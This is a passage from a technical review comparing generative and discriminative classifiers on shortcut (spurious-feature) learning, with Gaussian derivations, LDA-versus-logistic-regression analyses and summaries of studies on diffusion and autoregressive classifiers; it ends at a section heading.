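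Han and colleagues ran experiments on synthetic data with 30 examples, patches of length 1,000 and 20 hidden units. With n·SNR² at 0.75, the classifier memorized noise, reaching 100% accuracy on the training set and about 50% on new data. At 6.75, it learned the signal and classified both sets perfectly. They also tried 1.92, 3 and 4.32, and the classifier learned signal and noise to about the same degree only at 3. The diffusion model's balance between signal and noise shifted more gradually across the five settings. The theorems require d to grow at least as fast as n⁷m⁵, and the sizes used here are far from that, so the experiments suggest that the pattern extends beyond what the proof covers.

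They then placed 50 MNIST zeros and 50 MNIST ones next to patches of random noise. When they dimmed the digits to a tenth of their original brightness, the classifier relied mainly on the noise and its test accuracy was about 50%. At half brightness, it relied mainly on the digits and its accuracy was nearly 100%. The diffusion model reconstructed both the digit and the noise in both cases. The low-brightness result was similar with ten images of each of the ten digits.

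The noise in Han and colleagues' data has no relation to the label, so it is not a shortcut, though they connect their findings to shortcut learning. Their theorems compare a useful feature with a useless one, not two features that both predict the label. The researchers also never give the diffusion model the label or use the model to classify by likelihood. "Balanced" learning includes learning the noise. If n·SNR² is 0.01, the theorem implies that the diffusion model also learns mostly noise.

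The claim most relevant to shortcuts is a conjecture at the end of the paper, which Han and colleagues don't test. They hypothesize that diffusion models can learn rare or weak features, and that this could help when those features distinguish the classes in new data.

### A gradient that lasts

Li and colleagues tested whether a generative classifier's training signal lasts when there is a shortcut. They used CivilComments, a collection of online comments that a model labels as toxic or not, and treated toxic comments about Black people as the minority group. Both models were transformers, and the generative one was autoregressive and started from a symbol for the label.

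They computed the gradient of the loss on each individual example with respect to all the model's parameters and took its length, ‖∇_θ L(x_i, y_i)‖. They averaged these lengths separately over the majority and the minority at successive epochs (passes through the training data), then divided each model's averages by its own majority average at epoch 5. Two different architectures can then be plotted together, but the curves show only how each model's gradients changed over time, not which model had larger gradients.

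In the discriminative model, the majority group's gradient quickly fell towards zero, while the minority group's started high and eventually decayed. In the generative model, the two groups' gradients were very similar throughout training and rose slightly.

The discriminative curves are good evidence for step 2 of the argument, and the late decay on the minority is what we would expect if the network memorized those comments. The generative curves are weaker evidence that the model keeps learning about the core feature. Li and colleagues note that the gradient on one example doesn't go to zero, because there is always some way to make that example more likely. At a model's best fit, the gradients of different examples average to zero, but each one can still be large.

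The length of a single example's gradient can change very little when a model learns a feature. In a Gaussian model with 100 noise features and one core feature, all with a variance of 1, the typical length of the gradient with respect to the means is √101, or 10.05, at the best fit. If the model's mean for the core feature is wrong by 1, the typical length is √102, or 10.10, which is only 0.5% greater.

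The slight rise during training isn't a sign of useful learning either. In *Why Gradients Rapidly Increase Near the End of Training*, Defazio (2025) trained a language model with 120 million parameters and found that its gradient norm more than doubled towards the end. He traced the increase to an interaction between weight decay, the network's normalization layers (which rescale its internal signals) and the falling learning rate. For a normalized layer, the ratio of gradient norm to weight norm tends towards √(2λ/γ), where λ is the weight decay and γ is the learning rate, so it rises as the learning rate falls. A corrected form of weight decay removed most of the increase and gave a lower loss. In *ScheduleFree+* (2026), which uses a different training method, the gradient norm more than doubled with a weight decay of 0.05 and was more stable with 0.002.

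Defazio also points out that in this kind of training the gradient isn't expected to vanish even near the minimum, and that most of its size comes from noise. He measured gradients averaged over batches, while Li and colleagues measured them one example at a time, so his explanation may not account for their curve. But their generative model has a similar architecture, and weight decay alone can make the gradient grow, so the rise is weak evidence of which features the model is learning.

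A more informative test would track the gradient of log p(x|y) for the correct label minus log p(x|y) for the wrong one. Most of the loss on a comment comes from words that are about equally likely under both labels, so the total gradient could stay large even as this part shrank.

### Learning a feature eventually or in time

Even a gradient that does carry information about the core feature may act too slowly to matter. Wang and Pehlevan (2025), in *An Analytical Theory of Spectral Bias in the Learning Dynamics*, worked out the timing for linear diffusion models. They split the data into its principal components, the perpendicular directions in which the inputs vary independently of one another, at least in the linear sense. If a component has variance λ and the added noise has variance s², the error in the model's weights for that component shrinks as

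e^(−2ηt(s² + λ))

where η is the learning rate and t counts the steps. High-variance components come first. The time until the generated images have about the right variance in a given component is roughly proportional to 1/λ, so a component with a tenth of the variance takes about ten times as long.

The two means in the Gaussian example were learned equally fast because only the variances scaled their errors, and the variances were equal. A denoiser's weights multiply the input, as the weights in logistic regression do, so larger inputs produce larger gradients. But in logistic regression, a strong feature also slows down the others. In Wang and Pehlevan's formula, the rate for one component doesn't depend on the variance of any other, so strong features don't starve a weak core feature in this model, though it is still slow to learn.

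In photographs, high-variance components tend to describe broad, smooth patterns, and low-variance ones describe fine detail. A network that learns high-variance components first would learn a background of water before the shape of a beak. The strength of this ordering depends on the network. When Wang and Pehlevan trained fully connected networks on small pictures of faces, a component with a tenth of the variance took only about two to three times as long to learn. In the convolutional U-Nets commonly used for image diffusion, many components emerged together and the ordering almost disappeared, but it returned when they made convolutional networks much narrower. Li and colleagues used a large U-Net for their image classifiers, so the linear theory probably exaggerates the delay in learning low-variance components there.

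Li and colleagues' training records give some idea of the order in which such a classifier learns. On CelebA, the model reached about 90% accuracy, averaged over the two classes, while the faces it generated still had obvious flaws. Hair color, the core feature, is a fairly coarse property of a portrait. Later in training, a sample generated repeatedly from the same starting noise turned into a blond man, a rare combination in the training set. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that the model was gradually learning a weaker link between hair color and gender.

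Overfitting limits how long such learning can continue. On Waterbirds, the diffusion loss on held-out images eventually began to rise as the model overfitted, and classification accuracy fell. A feature that would emerge only after that point doesn't help, even if its gradient never fades.

### When the model has no room for the core feature

A model with too little capacity may never learn a low-variance feature. *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2024) studies autoencoders, which compress an input into K numbers and try to rebuild it from them. The best linear autoencoder under squared error keeps the K principal components with the highest variance and drops the rest.

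In the example with the shortcut 5y and the core feature y, suppose each feature also has independent noise of variance 1, and call the noisy features x₁ and x₂. If the autoencoder can keep only one number, the best choice is proportional to 5x₁ + x₂. The core feature contributes 1/26 of this total when the two features agree, the same share as in logistic regression, so the shortcut keeps its advantage. The autoencoder drops a number proportional to x₁ − 5x₂, which averages zero when the features agree and is far from zero when they conflict, so the compressed input loses the best evidence that the shortcut has failed.

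Balestriero and LeCun found that dropping an image's low-variance components removes information needed to classify it. They trained a classifier on TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs, using only some of each image's components. Test accuracy was 45% with the top components, which account for 90% of the pixel variance, and 55% with the bottom components, which account for only 20% and partly overlap with the top ones. The mismatch between pixel variance and usefulness for classification was worse when images had backgrounds or higher resolution, or when there were more classes. Images without backgrounds could be compressed to a fifth of their original size and still keep most of the information needed to classify them.

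They also found that autoencoders, including those with convolutional layers, learn the bottom components last. This differs from what Wang and Pehlevan saw in U-Nets, and the architectures and training tasks differ too, so neither result is enough to predict how a particular generative classifier will behave.

With enough capacity and training time, an autoencoder can also keep the useful features, but the reconstruction loss does little to make it represent them in a usable way. Balestriero and LeCun trained pairs of autoencoders on ten classes of photographs, adding a classification loss to one of each pair. Some reached the same reconstruction error even though classifiers using their compressed representations ranged in accuracy from 50% to almost 90%. Similarly, if the core feature accounts for very little of the input, a model's likelihood could be nearly as good without it.

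Training the autoencoder to restore a damaged input can help, depending on the damage. For linear models, adding Gaussian noise provably makes no difference to how well the learned features support classification. Hiding parts of the image can improve them, though the best size for the hidden patches varied between datasets. Diffusion models also add Gaussian noise, but they add it at many levels and needn't compress their input to K numbers, so the proof doesn't directly apply to them.

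Compression affects the image classifiers of Li and colleagues, whose diffusion models work on a compressed version of each image. Their main results use an encoder that other researchers had already trained. To check whether this mattered, they replaced it with one that cuts the image into patches of 8 by 8 pixels and keeps only the top four principal components of each patch's 192 color values. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 79.4% to 61.7%, while accuracy on Camelyon, where the task is to detect tumors in tissue images from a new hospital, rose from 90.8% to 93.8%. They conclude that the pretrained encoder has no consistent advantage. One possible reason for the large drop on Waterbirds is that the discarded components contained details of the birds, which no diffusion model could recover, whatever its loss.

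A later paper, *Joint-Embedding vs Reconstruction* (Van Assel, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), compares reconstruction with joint embedding, which trains a network to give similar representations to two altered copies of the same input without rebuilding the pixels. In the paper's linear models, reconstruction is preferable when irrelevant features are weak, because the important features then have the most variance, and joint embedding is preferable when irrelevant features are strong. In tests on ImageNet photographs, as the severity of three kinds of image corruption rose from the lowest level to the highest, accuracy fell by an average of 25.1% for a reconstruction method, and by 10.5% and 12.4% for two joint-embedding methods.

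Van Assel and colleagues also proved that a linear model trained on labels learns to ignore irrelevant noise if it has enough data. A linear model trained to reconstruct its input doesn't learn to ignore strong noise unless the alterations to its training inputs resemble that noise closely enough. A model that must account for the whole input can therefore use its capacity on things unrelated to the label. Training on labels avoids this problem but doesn't similarly protect against shortcuts.

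## Linear discriminant analysis against logistic regression on Gaussian data

In the Gaussian example above, the generative classifier gave the shortcut five times the weight of the core feature. But that example fixed both variances at 1, and the shortcut never failed. A classifier that learns the variances from data where the shortcut sometimes fails can weigh the features very differently. Li and colleagues studied this case with a model whose solution can be worked out by hand.

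Each example has a label y of +1 or −1 and three kinds of feature:

- The core feature is drawn from N(y, σ²), a Gaussian with mean y and variance σ².
- The shortcut equals yB with probability ρ and −yB otherwise. B sets its size, and ρ is 0.9 throughout.
- The remaining d − 2 features are pure noise, drawn from N(0, σ_noise²) whatever the label is.

In the main simulation, σ is 0.15, so the core feature has the wrong sign only if it is 6.7 standard deviations from its mean, which practically never happens. A classifier could get every example right from the core feature alone, or 90% of them from the shortcut alone.

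### Why these two classifiers

Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) is a generative classifier that fits one Gaussian to each class. The classes have separate means, μ₊ and μ₋, but share a covariance matrix Σ. Fitting it takes no gradient descent. The means are the averages of each class's examples, and Σ averages the squares and products of the examples' deviations from their own class mean. Bayes' rule then gives log-odds that are linear in the input, with weights

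w = Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋)

Logistic regression has the same linear form as linear discriminant analysis, so the two methods can represent exactly the same classifiers and differ only in which one they learn from the data. As *Exponential Family Discriminant Analysis* (2026) notes, logistic regression fits the weights directly and assumes nothing about how the inputs are distributed.

Li and colleagues chose LDA because it has the fewest built-in preferences of the common linear generative classifiers. Rotating the data rotates its solution in the same way. They rejected naive Bayes, which would have been easier to analyze but treats the features as independent within each class. That assumption holds in this dataset, so naive Bayes would have started with correct information that LDA has to learn.

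They did not regularize logistic regression, as in earlier theoretical work, because without regularization, gradient descent on separable data approaches the max-margin solution, which has the bias toward shortcuts described earlier.

This comparison is relevant to step 5 of the argument, which concerns how much weight a generative classifier gives each feature once it has learned them all. It can't test the claim that a likelihood loss keeps producing a gradient for every feature, because LDA isn't trained by gradient descent.

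### The weights LDA learns from unlimited data

Because the features are independent within a class, Σ is diagonal when there is enough data. Each weight is then the distance between the two class means divided by the variance within a class. The core feature has means of +1 and −1 and variance σ², so

w_core = 2/σ²

In the class y = +1, the shortcut has mean ρB − (1 − ρ)B = (2ρ − 1)B. Its square is always B², so its variance is B² − (2ρ − 1)²B² = 4ρ(1 − ρ)B². The other class has the opposite mean and the same variance, which gives

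w_spu = 2(2ρ − 1)B / (4ρ(1 − ρ)B²) = 2(2ρ − 1) / (4ρ(1 − ρ)B)

The noise features have the same mean in both classes and get no weight.

With ρ at 0.9, the shortcut's weight is 4.44/B. Since the shortcut is always B or −B, it changes the score by +4.44 or −4.44, whatever B is. The exceptions limit its influence by pulling its class means in from ±B to ±0.8B and giving it a variance of 0.36B². Without exceptions, the variance would be zero and the weight infinite.

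The core feature's weight is 88.9 when σ is 0.15 and 5.56 when σ is 0.6. Since the core feature averages +1 or −1, its weight is also its average contribution in favor of the correct label. On a typical minority example, the shortcut points the wrong way and subtracts 4.44, which leaves the correct label a margin of 88.9 − 4.44 = 84.4 when σ is 0.15 but only 5.56 − 4.44 = 1.1 when σ is 0.6.

LDA therefore relies more on features that vary little within a class relative to the distance between the class means. Li and colleagues describe this as a preference for "consistently predictive" features, but low variance is not quite the same as frequent agreement with the label. At σ = 0.6, the sign of the core feature still matches the label 95.2% of the time, more often than the shortcut does, but the two contribute almost equally to the score. LDA would classify 99.9% of the majority and 63% of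 the minority correctly, while a classifier using only the core feature would get 95.2% of both right.

On data like the training data, LDA still slightly outperforms that classifier, with an average accuracy of 96.2%. Relying somewhat on the shortcut helps there, and nothing in the training data indicates that this feature will later fail.

The result also depends heavily on ρ. The table applies the same formulas to other values, for LDA trained on unlimited data.

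| How often the shortcut agrees with the label | Shortcut's contribution to the score | Minority accuracy, σ = 0.15 | Minority accuracy, σ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | ±1.33 | about 100% | 90% |
| 90% | ±4.44 | about 100% | 63% |
| 95% | ±9.47 | about 100% | 12% |
| 99% | ±49.5 | 99.8% | about 0% |

When the core feature is very clean, LDA resists even a shortcut that almost never fails. With the noisier core feature, raising the shortcut's agreement with the label from 90% to 95%, the level in Waterbirds, makes LDA misclassify most of the minority.

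### The simulations

For their main comparison, Li and colleagues used 1,026 features, a noise variance of 0.36 and σ = 0.15. They varied the number of training examples and repeated the experiment with 25 random seeds. The two methods had about the same accuracy on data like the training data, but LDA did far better on the minority group and had almost no gap between the groups, while logistic regression had a large one.

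The learned weights explain the difference. Li and colleagues divided the size of the shortcut's weight by the size of the core feature's weight. This ratio was close to zero for LDA with as few as 16 training examples, but stayed substantial for logistic regression until there were thousands. Logistic regression also put more weight on the noise features, and Li and colleagues conclude that it reached good average accuracy only by relying on the shortcut.

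They also conclude that LDA doesn't use the shortcut at all, but the formulas suggest a slightly weaker conclusion. With unlimited data, the ratio is 0.05/B, which is small but not zero, and the core feature outweighs the shortcut on practically every example.

The result with 16 examples needs a different explanation, because the large-sample formulas don't apply there. About 19% of training sets that small (0.9¹⁶) contain no minority example, so they give no evidence that the shortcut can fail. With fewer examples than features, the estimated covariance matrix also has no inverse, so the low weight may be partly due to how the software handles this.

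Li and colleagues suspected that the variance of the core feature mattered most. To check, they raised σ from 0.15 to 0.6 and repeated the analysis. At the higher σ, LDA did consistently worse than logistic regression, both on data like the training data and on the minority.

Their explanation is that a generative classifier gives less weight to a feature when its values are less probable under the correct label. This fits the formulas, in which the core feature's weight falls to a sixteenth of its former value while the shortcut's stays the same. It explains why LDA got worse, but not why logistic regression overtook it.

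With plenty of data, LDA does worse than logistic regression partly because it treats the shortcut as Gaussian, when the shortcut takes only two values. The shortcut should contribute ±ln(0.9/0.1), or ±2.20, to the log-odds, about half of what LDA uses. At σ = 0.6 the core feature no longer separates the classes, so with enough data logistic regression's weights stay finite and approach the correct values. This matches the advantage that Ng and Jordan found for logistic regression when data are plentiful.

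### The phase diagrams

The results for the two values of σ show that either method can be more accurate. Li and colleagues mapped when each one is in what they call generalization phase diagrams, using training sets of 32 examples with 1,024 features. Each diagram varies the shortcut's size B and the noise variance. Each point shows which method is more accurate on data like the training data and which is more accurate when the shortcut fails. Separate diagrams cover different values of σ.

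| More accurate on data like the training data | More accurate when the shortcut fails | Where this happens |
|---|---|---|
| LDA | LDA | Typically at high noise variance |
| Logistic regression | Logistic regression | At low noise variance |
| Logistic regression | LDA | At moderate noise variance, with a strong enough shortcut |
| LDA | Logistic regression | Almost nowhere |

The noise variance determines how easily logistic regression can memorize its training examples, as it did in the data of Puli and colleagues. If the noise variance is 0.36, each example has a noise pattern of length about 0.6 × √1,022, or 19.2, and the patterns of different examples are nearly perpendicular. A weight vector of length √32/19.2, or about 0.29, then gives all 32 examples a margin of 1 from their noise patterns alone. Getting the same margin from the core feature alone takes a weight of more than 1.

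The max-margin solution is the shortest vector that fits the training data, and it therefore relies mostly on noise. If the noise had a tenth of that standard deviation, memorizing would take a vector of length 2.9, and using the core feature would take a shorter one. Li and colleagues give the same explanation in words, saying that strong noise features help a classifier increase its margin, while weak ones hardly help.

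The shortcut's size also affects logistic regression in a way it doesn't affect LDA with unlimited data. When the model fits the training examples mostly through their noise, every example has about the same influence on the weights. Each feature's weight is then roughly proportional to the average of its value times the label, which is 1 for the core feature and 0.8B for the shortcut. The shortcut contributes its weight times B on a given example, or about 0.8B² times what the core feature contributes. Once B is above about 1.1, the shortcut outweighs the core feature on a typical minority example.

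This explains the region where each method does better on one kind of test data. A strong shortcut compensates for the memorized noise when it agrees with the label, which keeps average accuracy high, but it does the most damage when it disagrees.

As σ rises, LDA relies more on the shortcut and the noise. Li and colleagues acknowledge that neither method is better everywhere, but add that B and the noise variance have no upper limit and that LDA should do comparatively better as either one grows. However, how often LDA outperforms logistic regression in practice depends on where real datasets fall on the diagram, and the region where LDA does better could contain very few of them even though it is unbounded.

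Li and colleagues say it is hard to assign a value of B or σ_noise² to a real image or text dataset. They placed their five benchmarks on the diagram according to which classifier did better on each. They put Waterbirds and FMoW, a set of satellite images, in the region where the generative classifier does better on both kinds of data. They put CelebA and CivilComments in the region where it does better only when the shortcut fails, and Camelyon on the border between the two regions.

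They did this after the results were known, so the placement describes those results rather than testing the theory. Any results would have fitted somewhere, because the four regions cover every possible outcome. A test would estimate a dataset's properties first and then predict which classifier will win.

### When the shortcut is noisy too

In Li and colleagues' model, the shortcut has no noise of its own and the core feature has very little. Two papers use Gaussian models that are more general in this respect. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) applies such a model to the features inside a trained network, citing earlier evidence that these features have largely the same covariance in different groups. *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for a linear classifier's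 accuracy on each group.

In their model, both the core feature and the shortcut are Gaussian around a mean that can be positive or negative. The separability m of a feature is its squared mean divided by its variance. Suppose a classifier gives the core feature a weight equal to its mean over its variance, and gives the shortcut τ times the same quantity. If the labels are equally common and the classifier has no bias toward either one, its accuracy is

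Φ( (m₁ ± τm₂) / √(m₁ + τ²m₂) )

Here m₁ belongs to the core feature and m₂ to the shortcut, and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below x. The plus sign applies to the majority and the minus sign to the minority.

The earlier calculation of LDA's weights carries over to this model and gives τ = (2ρ − 1)/(1 + 4ρ(1 − ρ)m₂). As the shortcut gets cleaner, τm₂ rises toward a limit, which is 2.22 when ρ is 0.9. The log-odds are twice this, matching the 4.44 found above. The core feature's term, m₁, has no such limit. It is 44.4 at σ = 0.15 and 2.8 at σ = 0.6, so LDA is robust in the main simulation because the core feature's term is about twenty times the most the shortcut can contribute.

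The data model comes from Sagawa and colleagues, who used it with very different settings to study overparameterized models. Their synthetic experiments had 100 core features, each with a variance of 100, and 100 shortcut features, each with a variance of 1. The majority group made up 90% of the examples. The core features have a combined separability of 1, and the shortcut features have a combined separability of 100. On these data, LDA trained on unlimited examples would classify only about 13% of the minority correctly, against 84% for a classifier that used only the core features.

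Sagawa and colleagues trained logistic regression on random combinations of the features, with extra weight on the minority groups, and didn't test LDA. The lowest worst-group error was 28.5%, for a small model, and very large models had about 55%. The extra weight makes a direct comparison with LDA unfair, but a generative classifier would have offered no protection here. Both sets of experiments use the same family of data, and which classifier does better depends on the settings.

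Pan and colleagues used their formula to work out how balanced the groups in the training data need to be. With both separabilities equal to 2, equal groups gave an average accuracy of 92.1% across the four groups. They then tried a grid of other mixes, and a tenth of these gave at least 91.8%. Training data can therefore be somewhat unbalanced without lowering accuracy much, which agrees with the small effect in the table above when the shortcut is right 75% of the time.

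A single linear classifier also does best on its worst group by ignoring the shortcut, whether it is trained with LDA, logistic regression or any other method. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2026) compares a single classifier with separate classifiers for the majority and the minority. If the core feature has mean ±1, the shortcut has mean ±2 and both have a variance of 1, a single linear classifier can't get its worst-group error below 15.9%. Separate classifiers can get it down to 1.3%, because each can use the shortcut in the direction that works for its own group, but using them requires some way of telling which group a new example belongs to.

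Some linear models do this without any generative training. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* proves that linear regression learns no spurious correlation when it is unregularized, but does when a penalty favors small weights. In that paper's data, the target is a linear function of the core features plus independent noise, so the shortcut adds no information about the target once a model has the core features. In Li and colleagues' data, the label is generated first and the core feature is a noisy copy of it. The shortcut therefore adds information about the label whenever the core feature is ambiguous, and a model that predicts well on the training distribution will use it.

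A classifier that uses both features is usually less certain when they conflict. In Li and colleagues' model at σ = 0.6, LDA's average score for the correct label is 10.0 on the majority and 1.1 on the minority. Nishikawa-Toomey, Kirsch and colleagues (2026), in *Active Learning of Robust Models*, prove a similar result for a linear classifier on Gaussian data and use it to choose which images to pay people to label. They average the uncertainty over all images from one source, such as a camera or a region, because a classifier can be confidently wrong about individual minority examples.

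### Networks on nearly the same data

The most direct challenge to the LDA result comes from *Generative vs Discriminative?* (Kasa, Raavi and colleagues, 2026), which argues that LDA's closed-form solution gives it an advantage when the data match its Gaussian assumptions. Logistic regression has to find its weights iteratively, and can end up with a poor boundary when there are few examples and many features. The comparison therefore mixes the effect of the objective with that of the fitting method.

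The second half of this objection is sound. The first half is weaker, because Li and colleagues' shortcut has only two values, which violates LDA's assumptions and lowers its accuracy at σ = 0.6.

To separate the two effects, Kasa and colleagues trained two small neural networks by the same gradient method on similar data. The shortcut was again right 90% of the time, but this time it had Gaussian noise added to it. The discriminative model was an ordinary network with 17,410 parameters. The generative model was MADE, an autoregressive network with 18,440 parameters that predicts a Gaussian mean and spread for each feature.

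The discriminative network had higher overall and worst-group accuracy than MADE at every training set size. When Kasa and colleagues added noise features, MADE's accuracy fell almost to chance, while the discriminative network's barely changed. MADE also gained little when they made the core feature less noisy relative to the shortcut, even though this is the change that matters most for LDA. Two small transformers gave similar results.

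These results show that a generative network doesn't automatically share LDA's advantage, but they are weaker evidence that the likelihood objective itself favors shortcuts. Noise features have the same distribution under both labels, so if a model had learned the distributions correctly, these features would cancel when it compared the labels, no matter how many there were. MADE's near-chance accuracy therefore suggests that it fitted the data badly.

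One possible cause is the learned spread, since Seitzer and colleagues found that networks which predict their own variance can stall on the examples they fit worst. Kasa and colleagues don't test this. A shortage of parameters is a less likely cause, because MADE's output layer grows with the number of features. With 64 noise features, MADE did worse than the discriminative network even though it had 42,372 parameters and the discriminative network had 25,346.

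## Why an exact model of the training data still uses the shortcut

MADE's poor results probably came from a poor fit to the data, but even a generative classifier that fit the data perfectly would have no advantage over a perfect discriminative classifier. If a model has learned exactly how inputs are distributed under each label, p(x|y), and how common each label is, p(y), then Bayes' rule gives the training distribution's own posterior, p(y|x).

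Cross-entropy training aims at the same function. If a discriminative classifier outputs q(y|x), its average loss is

average L_disc = H(y|x) + average KL( p(y|x) ‖ q(y|x) )

H(y|x) is the uncertainty about the label that remains once the input is known, and no classifier can reduce it. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far q is from p and is zero only when they are equal. The loss is therefore lowest when q(y|x) equals the posterior, so the two ideal classifiers give the same probabilities for every input that can occur in training, including every minority example.

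This also holds for diffusion classifiers in the ideal case, although they compute a bound on log p(x|y) instead of its exact value. According to *A Score-Based Density Formula, with Applications in Diffusion Generative Models* (2024), the term that the usual bound leaves out is the same constant for every image and label, so it cancels in Bayes' rule.

If generative classifiers resist shortcuts better, the reason must be that the data are limited, that training stops short of the ideal solution, or that the model is wrong in a way that happens to help. Limited data is the best understood of these reasons. In Ng and Jordan's comparison, the number of examples needed by naive Bayes, the generative classifier, can grow only as the logarithm of the number of features, while logistic regression may need a number proportional to it. Naive Bayes estimates each feature's distribution separately,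 so a modest sample can be enough to estimate them all accurately. The result requires, among other things, that most features be informative about the label. *Revisiting Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers* (2023) extends both rates to more than two classes.

Transformers show a similar pattern if they are large enough. In *Generative or Discriminative?*, Kasa, Gupta and colleagues (2025) trained text classifiers from scratch on nine datasets. The 12-layer autoregressive and diffusion models beat the discriminative one when examples were scarce, and their lead shrank as the data grew, but the one-layer versions never led. These experiments didn't test shortcuts, and converging with fewer examples only helps against shortcuts if the classifier the model converges to is robust to them.

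### When the posterior depends on the shortcut

The posterior uses a shortcut whenever the core feature leaves uncertainty about the label and the shortcut reduces it. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026), which is about predicting how well different algorithms will perform on a problem, includes this condition in its definition of a spurious feature. During training, such a feature carries information about the target that the core feature lacks, but it no longer does once the predictor is in use. An exact model of the training data has to use any such feature, because the feature does help predict the target in that data.

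*On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-distribution Detection* (2021) shows that, in a Gaussian case, the optimal classifier weights core and spurious features by the same rule, twice the mean divided by the variance. This rule doesn't account for whether a feature will still predict the label in new data, and the training distribution can't provide that information.

The exception is when the core feature completely determines the label. Puli and colleagues point out that the shortcut then adds no information, so the posterior doesn't depend on it. They place Waterbirds and CelebA in this category, since the bird's body determines what kind of bird it is and the hair determines the hair color label. Both ideal classifiers would be robust on such data, so real networks must fail because of limited data and the way training favors some solutions over others.

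Li and colleagues' main simulation is very close to this case. With σ at 0.15, the core feature leaves almost no doubt about the label, so the shortcut can add very little, and LDA's advantage there is in learning from few examples. Photographs probably leave more doubt. If a bird is small, blurred or half hidden, the background gives an exact model information that the visible part of the bird doesn't.

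### Three classifiers with unlimited data

The same Gaussian data with σ at 0.6 show how much an exact model can lose. Call the core feature x, and let s be +1 or −1 according to the sign of the shortcut, which agrees with the label 90% of the time. The exact log-odds of the label +1 are

2x/σ² + s·ln(0.9/0.1) = 5.56x + 2.20s

The first term is the log ratio of two Gaussian densities, and the second is the log ratio of the two probabilities of seeing that shortcut. LDA has the same first term, but its second term is 4.44s because it models the shortcut as Gaussian. A classifier that uses only the core feature has only the first term.

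Let c stand for the shortcut's contribution, which is 0, 2.20 or 4.44. Each classifier predicts +1 when x is greater than −cs/5.56. For examples labeled +1, x has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.6, so the accuracies are

majority: Φ( (1 + c/5.56) / 0.6 )

minority: Φ( (1 − c/5.56) / 0.6 )

By symmetry, the numbers are the same for the label −1. The overall figure is 0.9 times the first plus 0.1 times the second. Li and colleagues don't report these numbers, which were calculated separately using their data model.

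| Classifier | Shortcut's contribution | Majority | Minority | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core feature only | 0 | 95.2% | 95.2% | 95.2% |
| Exact posterior | ±2.20 | 99.0% | 84.3% | 97.5% |
| LDA | ±4.44 | 99.9% | 63.1% | 96.2% |

No classifier can beat the exact posterior on data like the training data, but it misclassifies more than three times as many minority examples as the classifier that ignores the shortcut. Perfect training with either loss would give this result. LDA's wrong assumption about the shortcut lowers its minority accuracy by another 21 points.

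Some researchers therefore don't count all use of a shortcut as a fault. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) measured how much a network relied on a shortcut and subtracted how much the optimal classifier relied on it. Their two features were Gaussian, so LDA was the optimal classifier. In one of their settings, the core feature is right 90% of the time and the shortcut 85%, with a correlation of 0.6 within each class. LDA's formula gives the shortcut about 41% of the core feature's weight. A network that matched LDA would have zero shortcut bias by this measure but would still make extra mistakes when the shortcut failed.

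### A shortcut that almost never fails

As the shortcut becomes more reliable, both models rely on it more, but their reliance grows at very different rates. The table uses the same formulas, with σ fixed at 0.6.

| How often the shortcut agrees with the label | Contribution in the exact posterior | Contribution in LDA | Minority accuracy of the exact posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | ±2.20 | ±4.44 | 84% |
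| 95% | ±2.94 | ±9.47 | 78% |
| 99% | ±4.60 | ±49.5 | 61% |
| 99.9% | ±6.91 | ±499.5 | 34% |

In the exact posterior, the shortcut's contribution grows as the logarithm of the odds that the shortcut is right. In LDA, the contribution is roughly half the number of examples per exception, so it grows about tenfold when exceptions become ten times rarer.

The very clean core feature, with σ at 0.15, contributes 88.9 on a typical example. LDA's shortcut term exceeds even this once the shortcut is right about 99.4% of the time, or wrong about once in 180 examples. An exact model would give such a shortcut a contribution of only 5.2. Its contribution would reach 88.9 only if the shortcut failed less than once in 10³⁸ examples.

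If the shortcut never fails, both contributions are infinite, because the model assigns zero probability to a failed shortcut. The core feature has the wrong sign only about once in 10¹¹ examples when σ is 0.15, but a Gaussian assigns every value some probability. The model's preference for consistent features therefore makes it follow the shortcut whenever the two features conflict.

If the core feature also had no overlap between the classes, a conflicting example would have zero probability under both labels. Bayes' rule would then give 0/0, so an exact model of the training data could not classify the example. A real classifier's prediction would depend on how it generalizes beyond the training data, which may differ between the generative and discriminative versions.

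### Counting the same evidence many times

A generative model can also exaggerate the shortcut by counting the same information more than once. Suppose the input contains k identical copies of the shortcut. The copies are right or wrong together, so k copies give no more evidence than one, and the correct contribution is still 2.20. A model that treats the copies as independent within each class adds up their log-odds and gets k × 2.20.

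The typical core signal is 88.9. Forty such copies contribute 87.9 and 41 contribute 90.1, so it takes 41 to outweigh that signal. With 60 copies, the model would misclassify nearly the whole minority, and its overall accuracy would be about 90% on data that the core feature alone classifies almost perfectly. When σ is 0.6, three copies are enough to outweigh a typical core signal, and minority accuracy falls to 38%.

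This is an old problem in text classification. *Tackling the Poor Assumptions of Naive Bayes Text Classifiers* (Rennie, Shih and colleagues, 2003) gives the example of sorting documents about Boston from documents about San Francisco. The words "San" and "Francisco" nearly always appear together, but naive Bayes counts them as two pieces of evidence. It therefore classifies a document that mentions Boston five times and San Francisco three times as being about San Francisco, because it counts six pieces of evidence for San Francisco and five for Boston.

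Repeats of a single word cause the same problem. Rennie and colleagues found that the model gave an average word a probability of about 10⁻²¹ of occurring nine times in a document, while the actual probability was about 10⁻⁴. Once a word has appeared, it is much more likely to appear again, so each repeat adds less information than the first mention. One of their corrections replaces a word's count f with log(1 + f), which gives nine mentions a little over three times the weight of one.

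A model that represents the dependence correctly doesn't need such corrections. In an exact autoregressive model, the first copy of the shortcut contributes 2.20. The model then predicts all the other copies with certainty under either label, so they contribute nothing. LDA's full covariance matrix also handles copies, provided they differ by enough noise for the matrix to have an inverse. The copies then share a total of 4.44.

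Logistic regression has a different protection because it fits the combined weight of the copies directly. If that weight is too large, the loss on the exceptions pushes it back down. Ng and Jordan showed that, with unlimited data, a discriminative classifier does at least as well as its generative counterpart, even when the generative model's assumptions are wrong, as they are here. Their result applies only to data from the same distribution as the training data.

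### Shortcuts that fill much of an image

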